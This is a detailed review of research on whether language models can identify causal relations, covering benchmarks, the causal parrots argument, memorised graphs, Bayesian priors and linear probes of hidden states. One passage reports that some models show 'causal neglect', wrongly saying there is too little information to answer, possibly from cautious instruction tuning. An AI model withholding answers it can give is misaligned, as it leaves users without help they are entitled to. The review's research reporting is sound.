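Adding A → C removes the only independence the graph implied. The larger graph can still fit the true probabilities, since the extra effect could be zero, but it can also fit any others. Reversing B → C is worse, because B becomes a collider. The graph then wrongly implies that exposure and the test result are independent when we don't know whether the person is infected, and dependent when we do.

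Reversing A → B turns the chain into a fork, which is Markov equivalent to it. Observational data therefore would not reveal the mistake, but an experiment that prevented exposure would.

Because each direction was a separate question, the models could also answer "yes" to both, which creates a loop that a causal graph can't contain. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave four of the models a single choice between A → B, B → A and no direct arrow. The models still drew too many arrows. Llama 3.3 70B chose a direction for 91.0% of the Munin1 pairs that have no direct arrow. Both it and Qwen3 4B missed every arrow in that graph that ran from the second-named variable to the first, so they may have been following the order of the names.

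The wording of the original prompts may explain some of the models' errors on indirect causes. All five prompts ask "does A cause B?", and for an indirect cause the natural answer is "yes". Three then ask how confident the model is that A "directly" causes B. The two that ask for reasoning do not, although the worked examples in one of them use the word "directly". With those two prompts, confident false arrows were more common for indirect causes than for reversed ones (55.2% against 46.4% with worked examples, and 35.2% against 30.3% without). With the other three, they were slightly less common for indirect causes. So the models do confuse being related with being a direct cause, but it is less clear that indirect causes are the hardest case.

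### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Models' false reports of direct causes matter more because they usually come with high confidence. The stated confidence was at least 80% in 80.8% of the cases where the cause was actually indirect and 84.6% of those where the direction was reversed. The figure for other pairs was 78.4%, so high confidence accompanies most "yes" answers.

Kumar and colleagues compared stated confidence with three other measures: the relative probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the share of the five prompts that produce the same answer, and the share of similar-sized models that agree. The table shows how often a randomly drawn correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, where chance is 0.5.

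| Source of confidence | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Agreement across models | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence is worse than chance, perhaps because the question is ambiguous. A model asked for its confidence "that A directly causes B" might reply "No, 5%", meaning that an arrow is very unlikely, but the scoring would count this as a "no" held with 5% confidence. This would explain why, for Llama 3.3 70B on the COVID graph, the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.61 and 0.75 with the two prompts that invite this reading, and below 0.02 with the three that either drop the quoted phrase or include examples such as "No, 90%". The ambiguity does not affect the false arrows, because both readings give the same number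 for a "yes".

Agreement between prompts looks most useful, but the comparison could not have reached statistical significance, because the smallest possible p-value with six graphs is 0.031, which rises to 0.19 after correction for six comparisons. Keeping only the arrows that at least four of five prompts supported removed 44.7% of the larger models' arrows and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33. F1, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed.

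### Causes within a passage

A reference graph covers causes in general, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. A model may also have to judge a particular case, such as whether smoking made the patient in a report ill. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys research on how well models judge particular cases and describes errors in both directions.

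GPT models tested in 2023 often reported a causal link between two events in a passage when there was none, an error Zhao and colleagues call "causal hallucination". One possible reason is that writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but seldom mention that two events are unconnected, so models are trained on few examples of unconnected events. Causal hallucination can be worse in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen models often make the opposite error, "causal neglect", answering that a passage has too little information to infer a cause when it has enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may have made them cautious.

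The survey also reports that models do well on short passages with a simple causal structure but much worse when an event has several causes of different strengths. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models did worse when passages were rewritten to put the effect before the cause, especially where no word such as "because" marked the link. All six models tested, which were of the GPT-4o generation or older, were also less accurate when text was added between cause and effect.

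### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why models are sometimes right about causes and sometimes wrong. It starts from a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. Language models can still learn about causes because the text they observe contains statements about them. Without such statements, a model of any size would seem unable to learn about causes from observation alone. For example, one can read in an encyclopedia that altitude affects temperature, instead of inferring it from measurements taken in many places.

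"Causal Parrots" uses structural causal models, which consist of a causal graph and an equation for each variable. It defines a "meta" version whose variables can themselves be causal facts about another system. "Altitude affects temperature" can then be one of the things that vary together in the data, and a model will learn to produce the statement by learning ordinary correlations between words. The paper conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly only in this way, by repeating causal claims from text, and that they repeat false claims too because the text may be wrong.

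Zečević and colleagues make a claim about where models' answers come from and conclude that models do not understand causes. The conclusion is harder to defend than the claim. By their own definition, a system is causal with respect to a question if it gives the correct answer about an intervention, wherever it learned that answer. They deny that models understand because they take understanding to mean learning from measurements, but most people do not understand most of the causes they know about by that standard.

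Wu and colleagues base their argument on a difference between language models and causal graphs. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph lets each variable depend only on its direct causes. Given "because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", the model has "rained" as an input when it predicts the last part, although rain is irrelevant once we know the ground is wet. But predicting each item from all earlier ones is the general rule of probability from which the causal factorisation starts, and a model that had learned the independence could follow that rule and still give "rained" no weight.

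### Memorised graphs

If models repeat what they have read, they should do best on graphs that appear in their training text. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues tested this on models such as GPT-4 in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). Amit Sharma worked on both this paper and the 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues.

Given only the name of a standard dataset, GPT-4 could often list its variables, with a perfect F1 score for the lung-cancer network and 0.75 for asia. This is hard to explain except by memory, since a dataset's name doesn't reveal its variables. Given the variables but no arrows, it reproduced every arrow of the asia, lung-cancer and burglary networks. Cohrs and colleagues had asked GPT-4 independence questions about the same textbook networks, and it found at most 26% of the independences in the lung-cancer network. The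 two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4, but it seems that a model can reproduce a graph without working out which independences the graph implies.

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. On one of them, about Alzheimer's disease, a method that relies only on a language model had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.93 on asia. The gap probably isn't only because the models had memorized asia. The Alzheimer's graph is also larger, with 19 arrows to asia's 8, and it includes every arrow that at least two of five experts proposed, though those experts disagreed widely.

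The model cannot have seen the new graph, but it may have read about many of the relations in it, such as the effect of age on brain volume. A score of 0.54 is therefore compatible with the parrots argument. A stricter test would use relations that nobody had discovered when training ended, or variables with invented names that no text connects.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the graphs, by asking each model to list a graph's variables from its source and subject. They suspected memorisation only for AsiaM, in five of the 12 models. Four of those five were among the larger models, so familiarity with the graph may explain part of the larger models' advantage on AsiaM, where their F1 was 0.68 against 0.48 for the smaller models. Familiarity is less likely to explain their advantage on COVID (0.40 against 0.28), because no model appeared to have memorised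 that graph. Memorising a graph did not guarantee good answers about it, since Llama 3.3 70B could reproduce AsiaM almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.94, but averaged only 0.64 when asked about the same arrows one at a time.

*DMCD* (2026) reports evidence against memorisation. In its method, a language model proposes a graph from descriptions of the variables. The developers asked the model to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind their test graphs, and to name the paper that had used each set of variables. They found no sign that the method depended on remembered graphs. But a model can absorb a graph without being able to name its source, and these tests don't show whether the model had read about the individual relations.

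The errors on direct arrows only partly fit the parrots argument. Everyday language rarely separates direct from indirect causes, so we would expect a model that repeats it to call both direct. But reversed arrows were almost as common as indirect causes marked as direct, and few texts claim that a positive test causes an infection. The reversed arrows look more like what GPT-4 seemed to do with independence questions, which was to treat things as connected because they belong to the same subject.

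### Should models help to draw causal graphs?

Scientists who want a causal graph often have too little data, or data that fit several graphs equally well. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a model that has only memorised the literature could help them with the relations that are already known. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give its answers.

Wu and colleagues would not let them count at all towards whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They object even to using a model's answers as a soft prior, which data can outweigh. Methods of this kind typically score each candidate graph G by adding two terms:

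score(G) = fit of G to the data + agreement of G with the model's answers.

Wu and colleagues argue that the two terms in the score may be on different scales, so that one far outweighs the other. The second term can also prevent the score from splitting into a separate part for each variable, which is what makes the search for the best graph fast. They also tested soft priors from GPT-4 on 14 small standard graphs. With prompts drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, most of the model's errors remained in the final graph. Better prompts reduced the errors, but Wu and colleagues credit this to the people who refined the prompts, and suspect that many published successes arose because researchers put known answers into their prompts.

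The mathematical objections apply to careless priors more than to priors in general. By Bayes' rule,

log P(G | data) = log P(data | G) + log P(G) + a constant,

so adding the terms is correct if the second is the logarithm of a real prior probability. If the prior treats each arrow separately, the score also still splits up by variable.

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to two variables having no link. This counts against the link by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the link is real and each observation adds 0.01 to its support on average, 1,000 observations add 10. Subtracting a typical penalty of about 3.5 for the extra complexity leaves about 6.5, which still outweighs the model's mistake.

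But data can correct a prior only where the candidate graphs make different predictions. Markov equivalent graphs score equally on the usual measures of fit, so the language model's answer determines the direction however much data there is. With more data, a wrong prior about whether a link exists will fade, but one about its direction may persist. Because language models often reverse the direction of causal links, this is a stronger reason for caution than the mismatch of scales.

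Kumar and colleagues recommend treating models' answers as soft priors that need outside validation. Srivastava and colleagues tried a simple version of this by starting the PC algorithm from a graph that the language model predicted. On the Alzheimer's graph, this reached an F1 of 0.67, better than either the model or PC alone. Where a study had published no data, they simulated some from the experts' graph, which gives a statistical method cleaner data than it usually has.

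Wu and colleagues instead propose letting models guide the search, for example by suggesting which arrows to try next, and using the data alone to choose between finished graphs. On ten standard networks, this approach found better graphs than ordinary search with GPT-4, and did about as well with GPT-3.5 or Claude 3. But Srivastava and colleagues found that language models had at least partly memorised some of these networks, including asia.

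The proposal also lets models do more than its principle allows, by removing pairs they rate "highly unlikely" to be causally related before the search begins. Unless a later step restores such a pair, an arrow between the two variables is ruled out by the model's answer. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the larger models answered "no" for 17% to 52% of the real arrows, depending on the graph. Removing only the pairs rated least likely to be related would lose fewer real arrows, but how many fewer depends on confidence scores that have so far proved unreliable.

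## Can language models work out causal answers from a graph or from correlations they are given?

A model that answers correctly about smoking and lung cancer may only be repeating what it has read, as the causal parrots argument holds. Some tests try to avoid this by putting all the information needed in the prompt, as either a list of correlations or a causal graph. The variables often have meaningless names, so the model cannot use remembered facts about them.

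### From correlations to causes

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced one such test, Corr2Cause, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question lists which pairs among two to six variables are correlated and which are independent, either on their own or given the values of other variables. The model must decide whether a proposed causal relation between two of the variables follows from this information.

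Suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. This list is complete and doesn't include A and B being independent given C, so they must be dependent given C. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

A and C are dependent whatever we condition on, as are B and C, so an arrow must join each pair. A and B are independent, so no arrow joins them. That leaves four possible graphs.

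| Graph | A and B, nothing known | A and B, given C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | dependent | independent |
| A ← C ← B | dependent | independent |
| A ← C → B | dependent | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | dependent |

Only the last graph fits. C is the common effect of A and B, and the answer is "yes".

Suppose instead that A and B correlate but are independent given C. The first three graphs all fit, since they are Markov equivalent, but A causes C in only one of them. The answer is "no", which means that the claim doesn't follow, though it may still be true. A model that finds one fitting graph and reads the answer from it will often be wrong.

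The "yes" in the first case also depends on the PC algorithm's two assumptions, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. If there could be hidden common causes, A and C might correlate only because an unlisted variable causes both, and we could conclude only that C causes neither A nor B.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, and none did well. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.29, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.26. GPT-4's accuracy was 65%, compared with 85% for always answering "no". BART MNLI, an older and much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had the highest F1, at 0.33.

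Reasoning models do far better. The table compares scores when the model answers in one go with scores when it first writes out the graph. The prompts differ between studies, and GPT-4's lacked the explanation of the PC algorithm that the later ones included, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | One prompt | Graph written out first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.29 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
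| o3-mini (2025) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The 2025 scores come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, which split the PC algorithm into four prompts. The 2026 scores come from *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, in which Sun, Nogueira and colleagues had each model fill in a fixed form listing the links, the colliders, and which arrows the independences do and don't determine, then answer the question from that form.

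They also describe how a model can go wrong without the form. On one question with five variables, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning. In one path it worked through, B and A both cause E, and A is linked to D. The model wrote that A is a collider, so knowing A opens the path. In fact, the collider is E, and knowing A closes the path. The model then deleted a real link between A and D, and so missed that D is a common effect of A and C.

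Writing more did not help by itself: when the model wrote the same analysis as ordinary prose before answering, its F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in a single run, mostly because it answered "yes" too often. The completed form did affect the answer. When Sun and colleagues hid the original correlations and substituted a valid graph that reversed the correct answer, the model switched to the new answer in 90% of cases.

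Giving the model correct graphs for a fixed subset of questions removed most of its remaining errors, largely because it had sometimes failed to produce a usable graph at all. The difficulty is therefore mainly in building the graph. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, o3-mini found nearly all the links and colliders (F1 of 0.99 or above) and scored 0.95 after directing the remaining arrows. It scored 0.84 on the final question, but that score also reflects mistakes carried over from earlier steps.

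### Causal questions told as stories

In Corr2Cause, the model has to find the graph. *CLADDER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark that gives the model the graph, along with probabilities, as a short story. CLadder is named after Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks questions by whether they concern association, intervention or counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone differently).

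Suppose being vulnerable to a disease makes people both more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to die. Half the population is vulnerable, and 80% of vulnerable people get the vaccine, compared with 20% of the rest. The death rates are as follows.

| Group | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 8% | 12% |
| Not vulnerable | 1% | 3% |
| Overall, as observed | 6.6% | 4.8% |
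| Overall, if everyone were in this column | 4.5% | 7.5% |

If the question is whether deaths are more common among vaccinated people, the answer is yes, because most of them are vulnerable. If it is whether vaccinating people increases deaths, the answer is no. One has to weight each group by its share of the whole population:

P(death | do(vaccine)) = the sum, over both groups, of P(death | vaccine, group) × P(group).

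One counterfactual question is whether the people who got the vaccine would have died more often without it. Their death rate would have been 10.2% instead of 6.6%, since 80% of them are vulnerable.

The paper's vaccination example has the same structure, but its numbers are inconsistent. Among vaccinated people, the death rate is 4% for the vulnerable and 1% for everyone else, so the overall rate must be between 1% and 4%, but the example gives it as 5%. The official answer, that vaccination does not increase deaths, is still correct.

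All CLadder questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores about 50%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 62%, or 70% with a prompt that made it extract the graph, identify the type of question and write out the formula before calculating. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-5.5 scored 81% when it answered immediately and 95% with a medium amount of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% and 94%.

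### Are the models using shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues do not think these scores show causal reasoning. The program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. In many questions about interventions, for example, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. Copies of the program's output have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned these patterns in training.

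To show how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and whether certain phrases appear. It scored 87%. They also deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, which lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted the probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

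These results show that a high overall score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. But the results for individual types of question suggest that the language models don't rely on the same shortcuts as the random forest. The language models in this table all used a medium amount of reasoning.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
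| Explaining away | 92% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 59% | 95% | 70% |
| Which variables to adjust for | 62% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 49% | 89% | 94% | 93% |

The random forest does no better than guessing on counterfactuals in which definite rules, not probabilities, determine what happens, but the language models are right about nine times in ten. The pattern reverses on collider bias. These questions give the correlation between two causes among cases that share an effect, and ask whether one cause affects the other. It never does, so the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". A model that had learned the program's patterns should find these questions the easiest, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worst on them. Some models still seem to mistake a correlation that comes from a common effect for a causal effect.

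The small drop in scores when the graph is deleted is also weaker evidence against causal reasoning than it seems, because CLadder chooses which probabilities to include according to the formula that gives the answer. Someone who saw death rates for vulnerable and other people, with each group's share of the population, could guess the right calculation without the graph. Above-chance scores without the probabilities are harder to attribute to reasoning, though the graph alone settles some answers and the story makes others easy to guess.

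Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest scored 79%, so CounterBench also contains patterns that help predict the answers without causal reasoning, and the language models evidently weren't using them. The models' ability may not carry over to new questions. They may also interpret the questions differently from the answer key, since it is odd for models that get 93% or more of one set of counterfactuals right to do no better than chance on another.

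### Predicting what an intervention removes

*Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler task with no probabilities. An intervention that forces a variable to some value removes every arrow into that variable, because its usual causes no longer determine it. If altitude causes temperature and we hold the temperature constant with a heater, changing the altitude no longer changes the temperature.

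The prompt describes a graph and asks whether one variable causes a change in another, then asks again after an intervention. The model's response counts as correct only if it is right about both the original graph and whether the intervention changed anything. The graphs are a single arrow, a common cause with two effects, and a chain of three variables.

When the variables were named with random letters, GPT-4-turbo scored at least 0.93 in every setting and GPT-4 at least 0.78, while Llama 2 ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Kasetty and colleagues then took names from a collection of real causes and effects. They compared prompts in which the intervention removed a well-known causal relation with prompts in which the same names had no known relation to each other.

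On the single arrow, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 0.57 when the relation was well known and 0.90 when it wasn't, while GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. On the chain, when the intervention fixed the middle variable, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.73, while GPT-4-turbo made no mistakes. Each figure is based on only 15 choices of names, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. The models could do the task with letters, so their knowledge of the world probably sometimes overrode the information in the prompt.

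### What renaming can and cannot separate

Changing the names while keeping the structure tests whether a model's answers depend on the names. Jin and colleagues found a strong dependence in models they had trained on about 200,000 Corr2Cause questions. The best of these, based on the small language model RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 of 0.95 on new questions. Its F1 fell to 0.68 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 0.55 when they kept the letters but reworded the proposed relation.

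The way the benchmark builds its graphs may explain part of this. Arrows run only from variables earlier in the alphabet to later ones, so a model could learn that a claim such as "D causes A" is never correct. A model that had learned this would make mistakes when the alphabet is reversed.

Newer models that had no such special training do much better. In single runs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.73 on the original questions, 0.72 with renamed variables and 0.75 with reworded relations. On CLadder, GPT-5.5 scored between 94% and 95% whether the names were ordinary, invented or chosen to contradict common sense.

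But renaming the variables leaves the rest of the question unchanged. The random forest does not use variable names as features, so it would do about as well on a CLadder question about "zory" and "qixy" as on one about vaccines. A stable score therefore rules out reliance on remembered facts about the variables, but a model could still be relying on standard phrases, the order of the numbers, or practice on the same kinds of graph. The Corr2Cause questions are also public, and Jin and colleagues recommended the benchmark for models that have not seen them.

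### Applying the rules to a given graph

The most direct test is to give a model a graph and ask what follows from d-separation. One practical use of d-separation is choosing an adjustment set, the variables that must be held fixed to estimate a causal effect from observational data. In the vaccination example, the set contains only vulnerability. Under Pearl's backdoor criterion, a valid set contains nothing that the treatment affects, and it closes every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

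In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Causal Effect Identification via Multi-Step Prompting*, Numan (2025) asked two models for adjustment sets on randomly generated graphs. The table gives the share of valid answers. The eight-variable graphs also contained one unobserved variable, which the models could not adjust for.

| Method | 4 variables | 6 variables | 8 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
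| Best random guesses | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini, separate steps | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner, simple prompt | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner, separate steps | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Giving the model separate steps made a large difference, but it also changed what the test measures. The steps were to list all direct and indirect causes of the outcome, then remove the treatment and everything it affects. The model can do this just by following arrows forwards and backwards, without checking whether a path is open or recognising a collider, so the 0.99 score doesn't measure its ability to use d-separation.

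Small open models do poorly when they have to find a valid answer themselves. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of two 2024 models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, on 126 questions with several correct answers. For example, a question might ask for any set of variables that makes two others independent. The most common answer in eight attempts was correct about 30% of the time. Choosing the attempt that did best when a program checked it against the graph raised this to 42%.

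The gap arises partly because votes for correct answers are divided among several valid sets. If a model gives four different valid sets 15% of the time each and one invalid set 40% of the time, the invalid set wins, although 60% of the attempts are right. A benchmark that lists only one correct answer can also mark other valid answers wrong. In a subset that Vaidya and colleagues examined, 11 of the 21 valid answers their method chose differed from the listed one. The strongest models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on such questions.

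### Larger graphs

Performance generally falls as graphs grow, although these tests cover a narrow range. In Numan's thesis, both models did worse on six variables than on four when they worked in separate steps. They did worse still on eight, which may be partly due to the unobserved variable. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 0.69 to 0.76 on six-variable questions when it answered in one go, below its overall average of 0.77. Writing out the graph first raised its score by 0.05 on five-variable questions and 0.12 on six-variable ones, so much of the difficulty appears to be keeping track of the structure.

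The number of possible causal graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. If we ignore the variables' names, there are 302 graphs with five variables and 5,984 with six. A model that reliably handles six variables may still fail on medical or economic questions, which can involve dozens.

A perfect score would show only that a model can apply the rules to a structure it is given. A short computer program can apply d-separation to any graph without having a concept of anything in it, and a student can do the same with variables called "zory" and "qixy". When Sun and colleagues replaced the written graph, the model's answers changed to match the new one. A model could have this skill without organising its own concepts of smoking, cancer and X-rays according to which are independent given which, or using those independences when it predicts ordinary text.

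## Is the direction of cause and effect encoded in a model's hidden states?

A model may answer a causal question wrongly even when its hidden state contains the information needed to answer correctly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang looked for such cases by comparing a linear probe's reading of the hidden state with the model's "yes" or "no" answer in the same run. The probe was right about 97% of the time or more, while the model was right about half the time. They conclude that models encode the direction of cause and effect but often fail to express it. However, they seem to have used different tests for the probe and the model.

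### The probe and the spoken answer

The questions came from CLadder, the benchmark of short stories that each describe a causal graph and some probabilities. Ding and Zhang used 80 "commonsense" questions and 80 "anti-commonsense" ones, whose stories contradict what people believe (in one, smoking prevents lung cancer). Each question also had a reversed version, so "Does c cause e?" was paired with "Does e cause c?"

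They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and trained a logistic regression on the commonsense prompts to tell the two directions apart. They then applied it unchanged to the anti-commonsense prompts. They counted the model's own answer as "yes" or "no" depending on which it gave a higher probability as the next word. All the models are open and date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Output accuracy | Share of "yes" outputs |
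|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.988 | 0.375 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 0.475 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.000 | 0.487 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.981 | 0.475 | 1.00 |

In the paper's main results, which differ slightly from these, the gap is between 0.47 and 0.62. These figures use the best layer for each model. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how Ding and Zhang chose that layer, but this matters little, because the probe scored at least 0.919 on every model at both layer 8 and layer 16.

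### Did they answer the same question?

The probe's accuracy of 0.994 must cover both the 80 questions and their 80 reversed versions, because 159 correct answers out of 160 give 0.994, while 79 out of 80 give only 0.988. So the probe's task was to tell the original questions from the reversed ones.

The model's task was different. The correct output was "yes" for only 47.5% of the 80 questions. If it depended only on whether the arrow runs from c to e, it would have been "yes" for every question that wasn't reversed. The scoring apparently used CLadder's own answers, which often depend on a calculation. In the vaccination example, a model could know that vaccination affects deaths, and not the reverse, but still be wrong about whether it raises or lowers them.

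Ding and Zhang also say that a model's stated answer relies on common sense. A model that did this would do well on the commonsense questions and badly on the anti-commonsense ones, but Qwen 7B scored 0.537 on the first set and 0.500 on the second. Qwen 1.5B and DeepSeek answered "yes" to all 80 anti-commonsense questions, so their answers are almost no evidence of what they took from the story.

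A fairer comparison asks the model directly about the arrow's direction. When Ding and Zhang offered c → e and e → c as options A and B, Qwen 7B chose correctly 98.8% of the time and Qwen 72B always did. The correct option seems to have always been A, so a preference for A could inflate these scores. But Qwen 7B chose A only about 37.5% of the time in another two-option format where A was also always correct. These models can apparently identify the arrow's direction if the question is clear.

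Qwen 7B answered "yes" to "Did c cause e?" 26.3% of the time, and Qwen 72B did so 68.8% of the time. The scoring counts every "no" as an error, and Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to the yes/no format. The question's wording is another possible explanation. If a story says that smoking prevents lung cancer, a careful reader could deny that smoking causes lung cancer and still draw a causal arrow from smoking to cancer.

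### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Even if the gap is partly an artefact, the probe's accuracy needs explaining. The probe may have memorised its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check for this, called a control task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so every occurrence of "the" might be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

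Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

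Ding and Zhang ran a control of this kind. They gave each pair of cause and effect a random label, which the question and its reversed twin shared. Control probes averaged between 0.64 and 0.69, which puts selectivity at 0.30 to 0.36. But only 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both the training and the test questions. A probe that memorised perfectly would get those right and guess on the rest. If all pairs were equally common, it would score

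13/31 + ½ × 18/31 ≈ 0.71.

The control probes came close to this ceiling, so a selectivity of about 0.3 was nearly guaranteed. Memorising pairs could not have helped on the real task, because each pair appears once in each direction.

High selectivity is evidence that a probe didn't memorise the labels, but the probe could still be using something else that correlates with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the stronger conclusion that the hidden states encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the opposite problem, that a probe may do well on random labels because the hidden states make each word easy to identify, rather than because of a fault in the probe.

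A better control tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes rely on a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. A probe that used only position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For causal direction, the obvious shortcuts to test for are word order, plausibility, and a general signal that the question agrees with the story.

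### What else could the probe be reading?

If a story mentions smoking before cancer, a probe could compare that order with the order in the question and never use the causal relation. To rule this out, researchers can vary the wording so that the order doesn't predict the causal direction, for example by also asking "Is cancer caused by smoking?"

Ding and Zhang tried five wordings on Qwen 7B, including a passive one and a Chinese one. Probes trained and tested on the same wording scored at least 0.96, but probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged only 0.67. The probe trained on the original wording scored 0.838 on the passive one. If the passive questions put the effect first, a probe that relied on order alone would have got nearly all of them wrong, so this one used more than order. The probe trained on the passive wording scored 0.500 on the original, which is chance.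 These probes did not find a single direction in the hidden states that represents "c causes e" regardless of phrasing, though one may exist.

Another check replaced the two variables' names with placeholders, and probes could still separate the pairs. But the placeholders swap places in the reversed question, so word order could still explain the result.

A probe could also use plausibility as a cue, since "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" sounds odd whatever the story says. The anti-commonsense stories don't necessarily remove this cue, because a story in which smoking prevents cancer still has smoking as the cause. Invented names do remove it. At layer 24 of Qwen 7B, the best of the layers tested, a probe trained on CLadder's commonsense questions scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets from CounterBench, which uses invented names, so it was not relying only on plausibility. At layer 16, which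 Ding and Zhang use elsewhere in the paper, the scores were 0.506 and 0.606.

Finally, the probe may detect that a question agrees with the story, whether or not the relation is causal. If so, the same signal would separate "Is Ann taller than Bea?" from "Is Bea taller than Ann?" after a story about their heights. One could test this by training the probe on causal questions and then trying it on other relations that have a direction. If it still worked, the signal would not be specific to causes. Ding and Zhang report no such test. They do rule out a narrower possibility, that the middle layers already contain the answer the model will give. When they passed those hidden states directly through the model's output layer, balanced accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.58.

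### Direct effects and common causes

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in their main test partly coincide with the form of the question. They base their claim on a more controlled experiment with six families of short items. In some, a affects b directly, while in others a and b share a common cause, or merely correlate, or the text uses the word "cause" but the evidence contradicts it. Two of the families describe identical correlations and differ only in what happened after an intervention. This is a much better test of causal structure, because a model can't get the answer from word association alone.

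Qwen 14B and the probe both answered all 24 items in every family correctly, so the experiment found no gap between them. The probe read layer 48, the model's last, where the model's answer can itself be read, so the probe's perfect score adds little evidence beyond the model's own answers.

When Ding and Zhang trained the probe without the two families that have identical correlations, its accuracy on the family with a direct effect fell to 2 of 24 (0.083), although the model still answered every item correctly. Under an older set of templates, a probe had accepted "a causes b" in all 20 items where a and b only shared a common cause, an error Ding and Zhang attribute to ambiguous wording. Their thesis does fit one case, in which Mistral, given terse wording, wrongly said "yes" to every item where a and b were merely correlated, while the probe got them all right.

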